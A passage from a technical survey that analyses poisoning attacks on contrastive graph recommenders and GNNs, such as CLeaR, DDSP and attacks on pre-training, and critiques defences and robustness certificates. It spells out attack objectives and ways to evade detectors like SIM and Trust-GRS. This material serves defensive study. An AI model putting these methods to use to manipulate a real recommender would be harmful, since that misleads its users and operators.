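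The proof sets the temperature to 1 and assumes that each node's two embeddings nearly match. Suppose they match exactly. The loss for node $p$ is then

$$-1 + \log \sum_{n} e^{z_p \cdot z_n}.$$

All vectors have length 1, so no similarity $z_p \cdot z_n$ exceeds 1 and the sum is at most $N e$. The loss for one node is therefore at most $\log N$, and the total is at most $N \log N$. The total reaches this maximum when all the vectors are identical.

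Now take the right-hand side of the bound. When the two copies match, the products are the squared singular values. They add up to $N$, and there are at most $d$ of them, so the largest is at least $N/d$. The bound is therefore at least

$$\frac{N^2}{d} - N + N\log N,$$

which is larger than $N \log N$ whenever $N > d$. Recommenders have far more users and items than dimensions. DouBan has 39,652 users and items, and the 2025 experiments used 128 dimensions. Per node, the loss can never exceed 10.6, while the bound can never fall below 319. Flattening the singular values lowers the bound but does not force the loss down at all.

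The bound is loose because of the last step of the proof. The line before it already gives $N \log N$, because the largest similarity between a node's own two embeddings is 1. The last step replaces that 1 with the largest product of singular values, which is at least 310 on DouBan. This step makes the bound useless, and it is the only place where singular values enter the proof. A lower temperature widens the gap between the two bounds.

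The four vectors from the earlier example show the problem. If all four are identical, the loss is 5.5, the worst possible, and the bound is 17.5. With two at (1, 0) and two at (0, 1), the loss is 4.0 and the bound is 9.5, still above the worst possible loss. Placing them at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) lowers the loss to 2.5 but leaves the singular values and the bound unchanged.

The conclusion may still be right. If similarities between different nodes are small, $e^s$ is about $1 + s + s^2/2$. The squared similarities of all pairs add up to $\sum_i \sigma_i^4$. Since $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ is fixed at $N$, this sum is smallest when all singular values are equal, so the loss approximately favours a flat spectrum. The term in $s$ favours vectors that sum to zero, which is why the last arrangement of four vectors has a lower loss than the one before it.

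In a 2020 general study of contrastive learning, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proved that with very many negative examples, the repelling part of the loss is smallest when vectors cover the sphere evenly. Wang and colleagues (2023) draw on that work in their proof.

Neither argument covers a whole recommender. The contrastive term had a weight of only 0.1 in the 2023 experiments and competed with a ranking loss that pulls users together. InfoNCE also acts only on the directions of the vectors, but the recommender's scores depend on their lengths too. Even a proof that the embeddings spread out would not show that the spread is what helps the attacker.

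### Evidence for the cause

The t-SNE plots in both papers are a poor guide to how widely the embeddings are spread. t-SNE projects embeddings into two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours close, but it distorts the distances between clusters.

Dispersion alone put the targets in almost no one's list. With no attack, the hit ratio in the four contrastive models was at most 0.02 per cent on DouBan and 0.01 per cent on Epinions. If dispersion matters, it makes unpopular items easier to promote, but promoting them still takes fake purchases. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would vary $\omega$ and check whether dispersion and the hit ratio rise together.

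The best replication of the basic finding comes from Mu and colleagues, a separate group who used 5 per cent fake accounts and five target items. Under CLeaR, the attack described below, the hit ratios were as follows, in per cent:

| Dataset | LightGCN | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.24 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Epinions | 1.30 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
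| MovieLens-1M | 0.29 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

At this budget the effect is no longer tiny. On DouBan, XSimGCL recommended the targets to the equivalent of about 266 users, 39 times as often as LightGCN did. The replication is not fully independent, because Mu and colleagues ran the attacks with a code library published by the researchers who discovered the effect. Any error in that library would affect both sets of results.

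The finding that contrastive models are easier to exploit for item promotion is therefore fairly well supported for this family of models, though the explanation for it is plausible but unproven.

### CLeaR

If spread helps the attacker, an attack could try to increase it. Wang and colleagues (2023) designed CLeaR to do this while also pushing the targets up the rankings. The attacker knows the model and repeats these steps:

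1. Train the recommender on the genuine data plus the current fake purchases.
2. Adjust the embeddings to increase $L_D + \alpha L_R$, where $L_D$ rewards dispersion, $L_R$ rewards a high rank for the targets, and $\alpha$ balances the two.
3. For each fake account, pick the items whose adjusted vectors are closest to the account's own, and spend the rest of its budget on the targets.
4. Return to step 1 until the attack stops improving.

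Calculating singular values every time would be slow, and their gradients are unstable. CLeaR uses a shortcut. Let $Z$ hold one embedding per column. Multiplying a random vector $v$ by $Z^\top Z$ gives a vector $v'$ that points mostly in the dominant direction. If the singular values are 10 and 1, for instance, a vector with equal parts in the two directions comes out with parts in the ratio 100 to 1. The dispersion objective is then

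$$L_D = -\frac{\lVert Z v' v'^\top \rVert}{\lVert v' \rVert^2},$$

which is minus the size of the part of the embeddings that lies along $v'$. Increasing it weakens the dominant direction.

The ranking objective compares each target $t$ with the last item on each user's list:

$$L_R = \sum_{u,t} g\big(y_{ut} - y_{u,\text{last}}\big), \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ e^x - 1 & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

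The function $g$ is nearly flat for users whose lists the target is far from entering. If the target falls 3 short, a small improvement adds only 5 per cent as much to the objective as it would for a user whose list the target is just entering. The users who are hardest to reach therefore have little influence on the attack.

CLeaR had a higher hit ratio than all eight earlier attacks in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, where the earlier attack AUSH was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. Some of the other margins were also narrow, and the averages over ten runs are reported without a measure of variation.

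Running CLeaR with one objective at a time gives the closest thing to a test of the dispersion argument. All figures are hit ratios in per cent:

| Dataset and model | Random attack | Best earlier attack | CLeaR, dispersion only | CLeaR, ranking only | CLeaR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan, SSL4Rec | 0.19 | 1.77 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| DouBan, SGL | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| DouBan, SimGCL | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
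| DouBan, XSimGCL | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Epinions, SSL4Rec | 0.82 | 5.12 | 1.58 | 3.59 | 5.56 |
| Epinions, SGL | 1.51 | 2.89 | 1.68 | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Epinions, SimGCL | 1.17 | 3.11 | 0.94 | 3.03 | 3.42 |
| Epinions, XSimGCL | 1.61 | 4.58 | 2.45 | 3.01 | 4.70 |

Wang and colleagues (2023) compare the dispersion-only attack with no attack and conclude that dispersion makes promotion easier. But the fake accounts in the dispersion-only attack also choose the target items, which raises the hit ratio regardless of dispersion. The random attack is a better control, and the dispersion-only attack beat it in only five of the eight cases. Adding the dispersion objective to the ranking objective helped every time, by between 13 and 98 per cent, which is stronger evidence.

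The reported experiments contain two inconsistencies. For SimGCL on DouBan, CLeaR has a hit ratio of 1.59 per cent in the main comparison but 0.99 per cent in the test of the two objectives. The lower figure would put it behind three earlier attacks. The paper also limits the number of optimised choices per fake account to the account's total interactions minus the number of targets. On Epinions, an average user has fewer than seven interactions and there are ten targets, so the attacker would have no choices left to optimise. The procedure used on Epinions, where CLeaR achieved its highest hit ratios, must therefore have differed from the one described.

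The attacker does not need to know the victim's model. With a plain LightGCN as the surrogate, CLeaR kept between 82 and 94 per cent of the hit ratio it achieved with full knowledge on DouBan, even though the surrogate had no contrastive loss. It also had the highest hit ratio of the attacks tested on NGCF and on GMF, a recommender based on matrix factorisation. On Epinions, it reached 1.00 per cent of NGCF's users, compared with 0.73 per cent for the best rival. The weakness CLeaR exploits is therefore not confined to contrastive models. CLeaR has since become a standard attack for comparison, including in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026).

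### SIM

Wang and colleagues (2025) also proposed a defence called SIM (Spectral Irregularity Mitigation). Weakening the contrastive loss would reduce accuracy, so SIM keeps the loss and looks for items with unusual embeddings.

After each pass through the training data, SIM finds the $k$ directions in which the item embeddings extend furthest. It rebuilds every item's vector from those directions alone and records the reconstruction error $\epsilon_i$, the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Most genuine items share common patterns of taste and should have small errors. An item that fake accounts have linked to an unnatural mix of users should have a large one. SIM flags item $i$ if

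$$\epsilon_i \ge \mu + \gamma s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the errors and $\gamma$ sets the strictness.

SIM keeps the flagged items, since some will be legitimate. For each one, it finds the $m$ users with the most similar vectors. In the next pass, it adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the average similarity between the flagged items and those users. This pushes each flagged item's vector away from those of the users most likely to see the item.

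Wang and colleagues (2025) compared SIM with three other defences for XSimGCL. Besides GraphRfi, from the previous section, these were BOD, which learns how much weight to give each training example, and DCF, which corrects the labels of examples that look wrong. The table gives the hit ratio under CLeaR in per cent, with recall at 50 in brackets:

| Defence | DouBan | Epinions | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
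| None | 0.36 (0.147) | 1.64 (0.239) | 0.15 (0.188) |
| GraphRfi | 0.03 (0.145) | 1.48 (0.240) | 0.05 (0.190) |
| BOD | 0.28 (0.144) | 1.62 (0.245) | 0.13 (0.190) |
| DCF | 0.22 (0.146) | 1.58 (0.244) | 0.13 (0.192) |
| SIM | 0.00 (0.149) | 1.44 (0.241) | 0.03 (0.194) |

Across six attacks and three datasets, SIM had the lowest hit ratio in 17 of 18 cases, and GraphRfi's was slightly lower in the other. BOD and DCF are designed for ordinary noise, such as accidental clicks, and did little against deliberate promotion.

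On DouBan, the hit ratios are so low that the differences involve very few users. The undefended hit ratio of 0.36 per cent is about ten users, which GraphRfi reduced to about one and SIM to none. On Epinions, where the attack was much more successful, SIM reduced the number from about 768 users to 674. The paper also says that SIM cuts hit ratios at least tenfold on DouBan and Gowalla, but its Gowalla results show no reduction that large for any model or attack. For SGL under random attack on Gowalla, the hit ratio fell by only a tenth.

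Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of SIM, its detector and its penalty, by removing each in turn. When they deleted every flagged item and retrained, the hit ratio fell to zero on all three datasets, so the detector must have flagged all ten targets each time. That includes Epinions, where the full defence barely worked, so the weak part there is evidently the penalty. They suggest that in sparse data, pushing items away from their most similar users also breaks up rare genuine matches, which limits how much suppression is possible.

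Recall was lower with deletion than with SIM, by 13 per cent on DouBan (0.129 against 0.149), 6 per cent on Epinions and 10 per cent on Gowalla. The detector must therefore have flagged many genuine items as well. With $\gamma = 1$, a setting used in the experiments, it would flag about a sixth of all items if the errors followed a bell curve. On DouBan, that would mean flagging roughly 5,800 items to catch ten.

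SIM pushes all of those items away from their most likely buyers. This harm barely lowers recall, because few users choose any particular unpopular item. A fairer test would measure how often genuine items with few buyers appear in recommendation lists before and after the defence, but the paper does not report this.

A provider would also have trouble choosing the settings. The best threshold varied between datasets, with protection weakening once $\gamma$ passed 3 on DouBan but already at 1 on the other two. The researchers could see this because they knew which items were the targets. A provider that has not identified the targets cannot measure their hit ratio, although it can measure recall.

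None of the six attacks was designed with SIM in mind. CLeaR predates SIM, and although it manipulates singular values, it is not designed to keep its targets' reconstruction error low. An attacker could add that error to the objective as a penalty, or choose filler items that link the target to one coherent group of users, so that the target's vector fits the common patterns. Until someone tests such attacks, the zero on DouBan is evidence only about attackers who do not know about SIM.

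### Trust-GRS

Mu and colleagues look for fake accounts instead of unusual items. They observed that a recommender learns fake users faster than genuine ones, probably because fake users are few and resemble one another. Their defence, Trust-GRS, therefore selects the 0.5 per cent of users with the lowest loss after five passes through the data. Fake accounts share targets, so the items that these users have most in common are likely to be targets. Trust-GRS uses this overlap and a version of PageRank, which scores nodes by their links, to calculate the probability that each item is fake. A user's probability of being fake is the average for the items they chose.

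The recommender then trains again with two changes. Suspect neighbours contribute less to the mixing of embeddings, and the contrastive loss multiplies the similarity between two different nodes by

$$f = r_1 r_2 + \beta\,|r_1 - r_2|,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the probabilities that the nodes are genuine. For two genuine nodes $f$ is 1, so nothing changes. For one genuine and one fake node it is $\beta$, set to 10, so training pushes them apart much harder. For two fakes it is 0.

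Trust-GRS reduced the hit ratio to zero for all twelve attacks on LightGCN, and for the two strongest attacks on the four contrastive models. For XSimGCL on MovieLens-1M under the CLeaR attack, correcting only the mixing lowered the hit ratio from 9.0 to 1.7 per cent, while correcting only the contrastive loss lowered it to 0.09 per cent. This is consistent with the contrastive loss causing most of the extra vulnerability, but the test does not isolate that effect, because the corrected loss also pushes suspected fake users away from genuine ones.

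The defence needs no labelled fraudsters, but it depends on a threshold for calling an item fake. Lowering the threshold to catch stronger attacks also flags genuine items, and recommendation quality fell by up to 31 per cent under CLeaR at the lowest setting. An attacker who knew the method could give fake accounts more varied histories so that the model learned them more slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that future attacks could smooth out such differences, but they did not test such an attack.

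### Sequential recommenders

Sequential recommenders use the order of a user's choices to predict the next one, so an attacker creates fake users with fake sequences of choices. Some of these models first pre-train on unlabelled histories. *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (2023) attacks this stage without knowing the model or sending it queries. It reports that a tiny number of fake users made real users see the target item thousands of times as often as before. But unpopular items start with almost no exposure, so even a rise from 0.001 to 2 per cent of users would be a two-thousandfold increase.

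Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, provide a comparison that bears on the dispersion argument. They attacked SASRec, which has no contrastive loss, and CL4SRec, which does. They used three sets of Amazon reviews, fake users equal to 1 per cent of real ones, and one unpopular target item. The table gives the target's hit ratio at 10 in per cent, for SASRec and then CL4SRec:

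| Attack | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLeaR | 3.51 / 0.34 | 2.98 / 1.85 | 2.26 / 1.97 |
| Attack on pre-training | 2.45 / 2.67 | 2.87 / 3.27 | 4.30 / 4.06 |
| DDSP | 4.29 / 3.17 | 5.94 / 4.07 | 4.66 / 4.32 |

CLeaR promoted the target less in the contrastive model on all three datasets, the opposite of the result for graph recommenders. But the surrogate was a SASRec model trained on 10 per cent of the data, so the attack fitted one victim better than the other. The earlier attack on pre-training did slightly better against the contrastive model on two of the three datasets. The researchers used a single target item, so differences this small could depend on which item they picked.

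Zhao and colleagues propose a new attack, DDSP. Earlier attacks promote the target item by pushing down items that users like, which lowers the quality of recommendations and may alert the operator. DDSP instead minimises the squared difference between the target's score and the scores of the items already on each user's list, so that the target joins those items without displacing them. Lowering the scores of the listed items would also reduce this difference, so DDSP trains on the ordinary recommendation loss at the same time, which helps keep those scores high.

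DDSP also builds more varied fake sequences. A surrogate trained to favour the target item tends to repeat it, which looks suspicious and links the target to few other items. To avoid this, DDSP extends each sequence one item at a time, scoring candidates on both their relevance and their distance from the items already in the sequence.

The attacks' side effects differed most for CL4SRec on the Beauty data. The attack on pre-training cut the model's ordinary hit ratio from 7.6 to 3.7 per cent, a drop any operator would notice. DDSP promoted the target item to more users but lowered that ratio only to 7.3 per cent.

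## Guarantees against every attack within a budget

Most of the defences described so far have been tested only against attacks that took no account of them, which is little evidence that they would withstand an attack designed to defeat them. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. For node classification, it guarantees that the model $g$ gives node $v$ the same class on every graph $G'$ that differs from $G$ by at most $k$ edges. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gave the first such guarantee for GNNs against changes to the graph's structure.

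A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that have both a correct prediction and a certificate at a given budget. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack within that budget. A node without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof may be too loose to show it.

### Voting over thinned graphs

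The most common method is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the graph, dropping each edge from each copy with probability $\beta$, then has the model classify a node in every copy and returns the most frequent class.

Suppose an attacker changes $k$ edges. We thin the clean and attacked graphs with the same random draws, so that an edge present in both is either kept in both or deleted from both. The two thinned graphs can then differ only if at least one changed edge survives. All $k$ are deleted with probability $\beta^k$, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than $1-\beta^k$.

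With $\beta = 0.95$ and five changed edges, all five vanish with probability 0.774, so vote shares move by at most 0.226. The leading class could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it, so a lead above 0.452 cannot be overturned. If the leading class has 0.80 of the vote and the runner-up has 0.15, the lead of 0.65 is safe against up to seven changes.

This argument holds for any model and any attack method, but it covers only a limited number of changes. A lead cannot exceed 1, so $\beta^k$ must be greater than one half, which allows at most 13 changes at $\beta = 0.95$. Dropping more edges raises this limit but leaves the model less of the graph to use.

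If the attacker only adds edges, a smaller lead is enough. Whether the false edges vanish is independent of which genuine edges survive, so in the copies without false edges the votes split as they did before the attack. The leader keeps at least $\beta^k p_A$ and the runner-up gets at most $\beta^k p_B + 1 - \beta^k$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their original shares. The leader therefore wins whenever

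$$p_A - p_B > \frac{1}{\beta^k} - 1,$$

which is 0.292 in the example.

### Certifying embeddings

A contrastive encoder produces embeddings instead of classes, so there are no class votes to count. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) defines an encoder as robust at a node if, after any attack within the budget, the node's embedding is still closer to its positive sample, such as another copy of the same node, than to any negative sample.

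Their method, RES (Randomized Edgedrop Smoothing), converts these similarities into probabilities of a match and averages them over thinned graphs. The positive sample's lead over the best negative sample has to exceed $2\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d}{e}}{\binom{d+k}{e}}\,\beta^k.$$

Here $d$ is the number of edges around the node and $e$ is the number left after thinning. Without the fraction, this would be the simple bound. The fraction is the chance that none of the $e$ remaining edges is the attacker's, which $\beta^k$ already accounts for, so the formula counts the same event twice. This makes the bound stricter than necessary, so its certificates are still valid, but some nodes that could be certified are not. With 20 edges around a node, one edge left after thinning, $\beta = 0.95$ and five false edges, the required lead rises from 0.452 to 0.762. With two edges left,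 it exceeds 1, so no certificate is possible.

The reported certificates require labels, although the definition does not, because Lin and colleagues could not estimate the match probabilities directly. They instead fitted a classifier to the embeddings and counted its predictions over 200 thinned copies. The results are ordinary voting certificates for the encoder and classifier together.

They also offer a proof that robust embeddings lead to robust predictions in later tasks, but it relies on the false claim that the contrastive loss is below 1 whenever a node is closer to its positive sample than to every negative one. With two negative samples that are only slightly farther away than the positive one, the loss is about 1.1. The certified accuracies do not depend on this step, because they come from counting the classifier's votes.

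On OGB-arXiv, RES certified 43.96 per cent accuracy against an attacker who adds up to ten edges. By the simple bound, certifying against ten added edges requires dropping at least 93.3 per cent of the edges in each copy of the graph. Clean accuracy was still 65.2 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for GRACE without RES. On Cora, it was 79.7 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues avoided a loss of accuracy by also dropping edges from one of the two copies during training, so the encoder learned to work with few edges.

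Dropping edges works much better than flipping pairs of nodes at random. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, so flipping 1 per cent of them would add about 37,000 false edges to 5,429 real ones. With random flipping, GRACE classified at most 27 per cent of Cora's nodes correctly under Nettack, compared with 79.4 per cent with RES. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) had dealt with this problem by setting separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges.

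The RES guarantee covers only evasion attacks, since it assumes the encoder was trained on a clean graph. Lin and colleagues tested on graphs poisoned by CLGA, but gave them to the encoder only after training.

### Injected nodes

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, consider an attacker who adds up to $\rho$ nodes with any features and at most $\tau$ edges each. Ten nodes with five edges each bring 50 edges, and at $\beta = 0.95$ all 50 vanish only 7.7 per cent of the time. Lai and colleagues therefore delete whole nodes as well as edges. If $p_n$ and $p_e$ are the deletion probabilities, all the attacker's edges vanish with probability

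$$\tilde p = \big(p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}.$$

An injected node does no harm if the smoothing removes the node or all of its edges. An edge disappears if the smoothing deletes it or the genuine node at its other end. With $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, the probability $\tilde p$ that all ten nodes are harmless is 0.908.

Their theorem certifies a prediction when the lead exceeds $1/\tilde p - 1$, which is the rule for added edges. But that rule requires the loss of false edges to be independent of the votes, and deleting genuine nodes can affect both.

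For example, let $p_n = 0.4$ and $p_e = 0$, and let the attacker link one new node to a genuine node $u$. Suppose a two-class model is always right when $u$ is present and right half the time when $u$ is deleted. The correct class then has 80 per cent of the votes, a lead of 0.6. Since $\tilde p$ is 0.64, the theorem requires a lead of only 0.56 and certifies the prediction. But the false edge survives in 36 per cent of copies, and the model was right in all of these before the attack. If the edge reverses those votes, the correct class falls to 44 per cent and loses.

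The simple bound, $2(1-\tilde p)$, remains valid because it does not assume independence. In the ten-node example, it requires a lead of 0.184, while the theorem requires 0.101, so the published certified accuracies may be somewhat too high.

Lai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 73.5 per cent on Cora-ML and a certified accuracy of 72.9 per cent against evasion attacks that inject ten nodes. Dropping edges alone certified nothing at that budget. The clean accuracy is much lower than the 81.6 per cent an ordinary GCN scored. Much of the protection comes from ignoring the graph. At $p_n = 0.9$, the target loses all its edges in at least nine copies out of ten, so the model has to rely on the target's features. A network that never uses edges is immune to nodes injected after training, so Lai and colleagues kept only the settings that beat such a network on clean data.

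### From evasion to poisoning

The same proof can cover poisoning if training is treated as part of the model. The defender trains a new model on each thinned graph and combines their predictions by vote. Poisoning is a harder problem because a false edge anywhere in the training graph can change the weights.

With $p_e = 0.8$ and $p_n = 0.9$, Lai and colleagues certified 31.1 per cent accuracy on Cora-ML against ten nodes injected before training, and clean accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent. For 50 nodes, certified accuracy was only 0.8 per cent, but accuracy under an actual attack of that size was still 54.3 per cent. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a model is vulnerable in practice.

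A variant has much better reported results. It ignores votes from copies in which the target has no edges, and assumes that the attacker at most doubles any node's number of edges. With $p_e = 0.1$, its clean accuracy was 78.4 per cent and its certified accuracy against ten nodes was 53.3 per cent. However, its theorem cannot certify anything once $\tilde p$ falls below one half, which happens at 19 nodes with these settings. Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 42.9 per cent at 20 nodes and 2.1 per cent at 50. Those results do not follow from the published theorem, which casts doubt on the figure for ten nodes as well.

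### Certified recommendation lists

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommenders against fake users. It trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and fills each user's list with the items they recommend most often. The attack does not affect recommenders whose samples contain no fake users. The certificate guarantees that at least $r$ of the items a user wants stay in the list, no matter what ratings up to $e$ fake users submit.

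By default, PORE trains 100,000 recommenders on MovieLens 100K, each on a sample of 200 of the 943 users, and each recommends one item per user. A single fake user appears in about 21 per cent of samples, but with ten fake users about 91 per cent contain at least one. PORE can still guarantee something because each affected recommender recommends only one item per user, so an attacker who wants to push several items into a user's list has to divide the corrupted votes among them. An older certificate for classifiers, which Jia and colleagues adapted for comparison, handles items one at a time. On MovieLens-10M, it gave no guarantee once there was a single fake user.

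Voting barely affected recommendation quality when there was no attack. On MovieLens-100K, the share of top-ten recommendations that were relevant was 0.333 for PORE and 0.331 for a single recommender of the same type. On MovieLens-1M, it was 0.263 for PORE and 0.270 for the single recommender.

The guarantees themselves shrink quickly. Lai and colleagues adapted bi-smoothing to recommendation and compared it with PORE on MovieLens 100K. The table gives the share of the top ten that is certain to be relevant:

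| Fake users | PORE | Bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Ten fake users are about 1 per cent of the total, a usual budget in promotion attacks. With that many, bi-smoothing guarantees each user an average of 0.18 relevant items, down from about two. Its advantage over PORE is partly due to assuming a weaker attacker, because it limits each fake user to ten ratings while PORE allows them to rate every film.

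Neither method certifies against item promotion, because even if nine of ten recommended items are guaranteed to stay, the target item could take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues do not bound how many users could see a promoted item, and leave this to future work.

PORE also calculates its guarantee from clean ratings, which a provider already under attack does not have. A certificate that covers both additions and deletions avoids this problem. If the attack was within the budget, the clean graph is within the same distance of the poisoned one, so a prediction certified on the poisoned graph is the same one the clean graph would have given.

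### Splitting the graph

Voting over random copies leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, because the defender estimates vote shares from a sample. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PGNNCert, which removes that chance. A fixed hash function assigns each edge to one of $S$ subgraphs, and the defender trains one classifier on each subgraph. An edge that the attacker adds or deletes can affect only one classifier. If 45 classifiers predict one class and 10 predict another, 17 changed edges cannot reverse the result.

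A second version assigns each edge to a subgraph according to the node that sends information along it, so an injected node affects only one classifier, however many edges it has. With 60 subgraphs of Cora-ML, this version certified 58.8 per cent accuracy against 25 changes made before training. On the clean graph it scored 67.5 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary GCN. Metattack with a budget of 40 lowered the second version's accuracy only to 66.1 per cent. The certified budget is about 0.3 per cent of the edges, whereas Metattack's usual budget is 5 per cent.

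Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. When Cora-ML is split into more than about 50 subgraphs, each has hardly any edges, and the classifiers behave like networks that ignore the graph. Dividing the 7,981 edges among 60 subgraphs leaves about 133 in each for 2,810 nodes, so at least nine nodes in ten receive nothing from a neighbour. A model that ignored edges would keep its full accuracy under any number of edge changes, so a defence's certified accuracy means little unless its clean accuracy is well above that model's.

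Gosch and colleagues (2026) propose ST-GPA, which tries to restore useful structure after the graph is split. In each subgraph, a link predictor adds edges that seem likely. The predictor uses only that subgraph's data, so one poisoned edge still affects only one classifier. ST-GPA can also add guessed class labels, which extends the certificate to attackers who falsify labels. Gosch and colleagues report consistently stronger guarantees than plain splitting on several datasets. *AuditVotes* (2025) uses a similar idea for randomised smoothing, repairing the thinned graphs before the model classifies them.

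The computation these methods need varies widely, as the settings used in the experiments show:

| Method | Attack covered | Models trained | Votes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RES | Edges added after training | 1 | 200 |
| Bi-smoothing | Nodes injected after training | 1 | 100,000 |
| Bi-smoothing | Nodes injected before training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PORE | Fake users added before training | 100,000 | 100,000 |
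| PGNNCert | Graph changes before training | 60 | 60 |

PORE's recommenders are small, and all of these models can train in parallel, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a large GNN 60 times takes a lot of computation.

### Signed networks

No one appears to have published a certificate against sign flips in signed networks. The nearest results concern other kinds of poisoning. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies GNNs against changes to node features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers false class labels on nodes, not false signs on links.

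Splitting could in principle fill the gap. A defender could assign each link to a group according to the two people it joins, train a sign predictor on each group, and combine their predictions by vote. A flipped sign would then affect only one predictor.

The obstacle is the size of the attacks. Flipping 5 per cent of the signs in Bitcoin-Alpha changes about 1,200 links. Even if the predictors voted unanimously, their result would be guaranteed to hold only with more than 2,400 groups, which would leave each predictor about ten links to learn from.

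## Which defences carry over from one setting to another

A defence made for one kind of graph model can protect another only if three conditions hold:

1. Clean data in the new setting have the property that the defence relies on.
2. The attack disturbs that property.
3. Undoing the disturbance gives the model back the information it needs.

Zhou and colleagues adapted balance learning from defences for unsigned graphs, but it failed to recover the original signs. Clean signed networks are mostly balanced, and balance-attack reduces that balance. Balance learning restored it, but introduced more wrong signs than it corrected.

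Nearly every defence other than voting-based certificates depends on an assumption about the data. The proofs for these certificates assume nothing about what clean data look like, but the certificates guarantee little if the attacker can make more than a small number of changes.

### Four kinds of defence for node classification

**Removing edges between dissimilar nodes.** GCN-Jaccard deletes suspicious edges before training. For each edge, it divides the number of features that both nodes have by the number that at least one of them has:

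$$J_{ij} = \frac{|F_i \cap F_j|}{|F_i \cup F_j|}.$$

The defence drops the edge if $J_{ij}$ is at or below a threshold. If two papers have 20 listed words each and share two of them, they score 2/38, or about 0.05. Lee and Park set the threshold at 0.01, which for papers of this length removes only the edges between papers with no words in common.

GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of each pair of linked nodes. An edge with a similarity below 0.1 gets a weight of zero, and the other weights depend on how similar the nodes are. GNNGuard also blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before. The first layer compares raw features, but later layers compare vectors that have already been mixed with those of linked nodes. If the first layer keeps a false edge, this mixing makes the edge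 look more genuine in later layers.

**Low-rank approximation.** GCN-SVD is based on the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affect the smaller singular values of the adjacency matrix. It keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and passes the resulting matrix of fractional weights to an ordinary GCN.

**Learning a cleaner graph.** Pro-GNN trains a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the classifier, by minimising

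$$L_{\text{train}} + \beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1.$$

The terms after the training loss keep $S$ close to the observed graph and penalise edges between nodes with dissimilar features. They also favour a low rank, through $\|S\|_*$ (the sum of the singular values), and few edges, through $\|S\|_1$ (the sum of the absolute entries). After each update, Pro-GNN forces every entry of $S$ to lie between 0 and 1. These steps slow training, and Ai and colleagues found that Pro-GNN trained on Cora at about a ninth of the speed of a plain GCN.

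**Adversarial training.** Here the defender trains the model on the most harmful graphs $A'$ within some budget of the training graph:

$$\min_\theta \max_{A'} L\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big).$$

### Tests by attackers who know the defence

A defence must work for node classification before its protection can carry over to another setting. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category.

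Four of the seven defences were GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN. The others were RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector; GRAND, which trains on randomly blanked features; and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

The attacker knew the data, the model and the defence, and could change up to 15 per cent of the edges. For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues used Metattack and a new attack, Meta-PGD. Both compute gradients through training, but Meta-PGD treats edge changes as fractions until the end, so it can reverse early choices that turn out badly. As a control, they also tested the defended models against attacks computed on an ordinary GCN, as most papers do. They retuned the GCN and every defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

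GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break. The attacker only has to choose edges that the filter keeps, and an ordinary gradient attack does this automatically because the gradient is zero for edges the filter drops.

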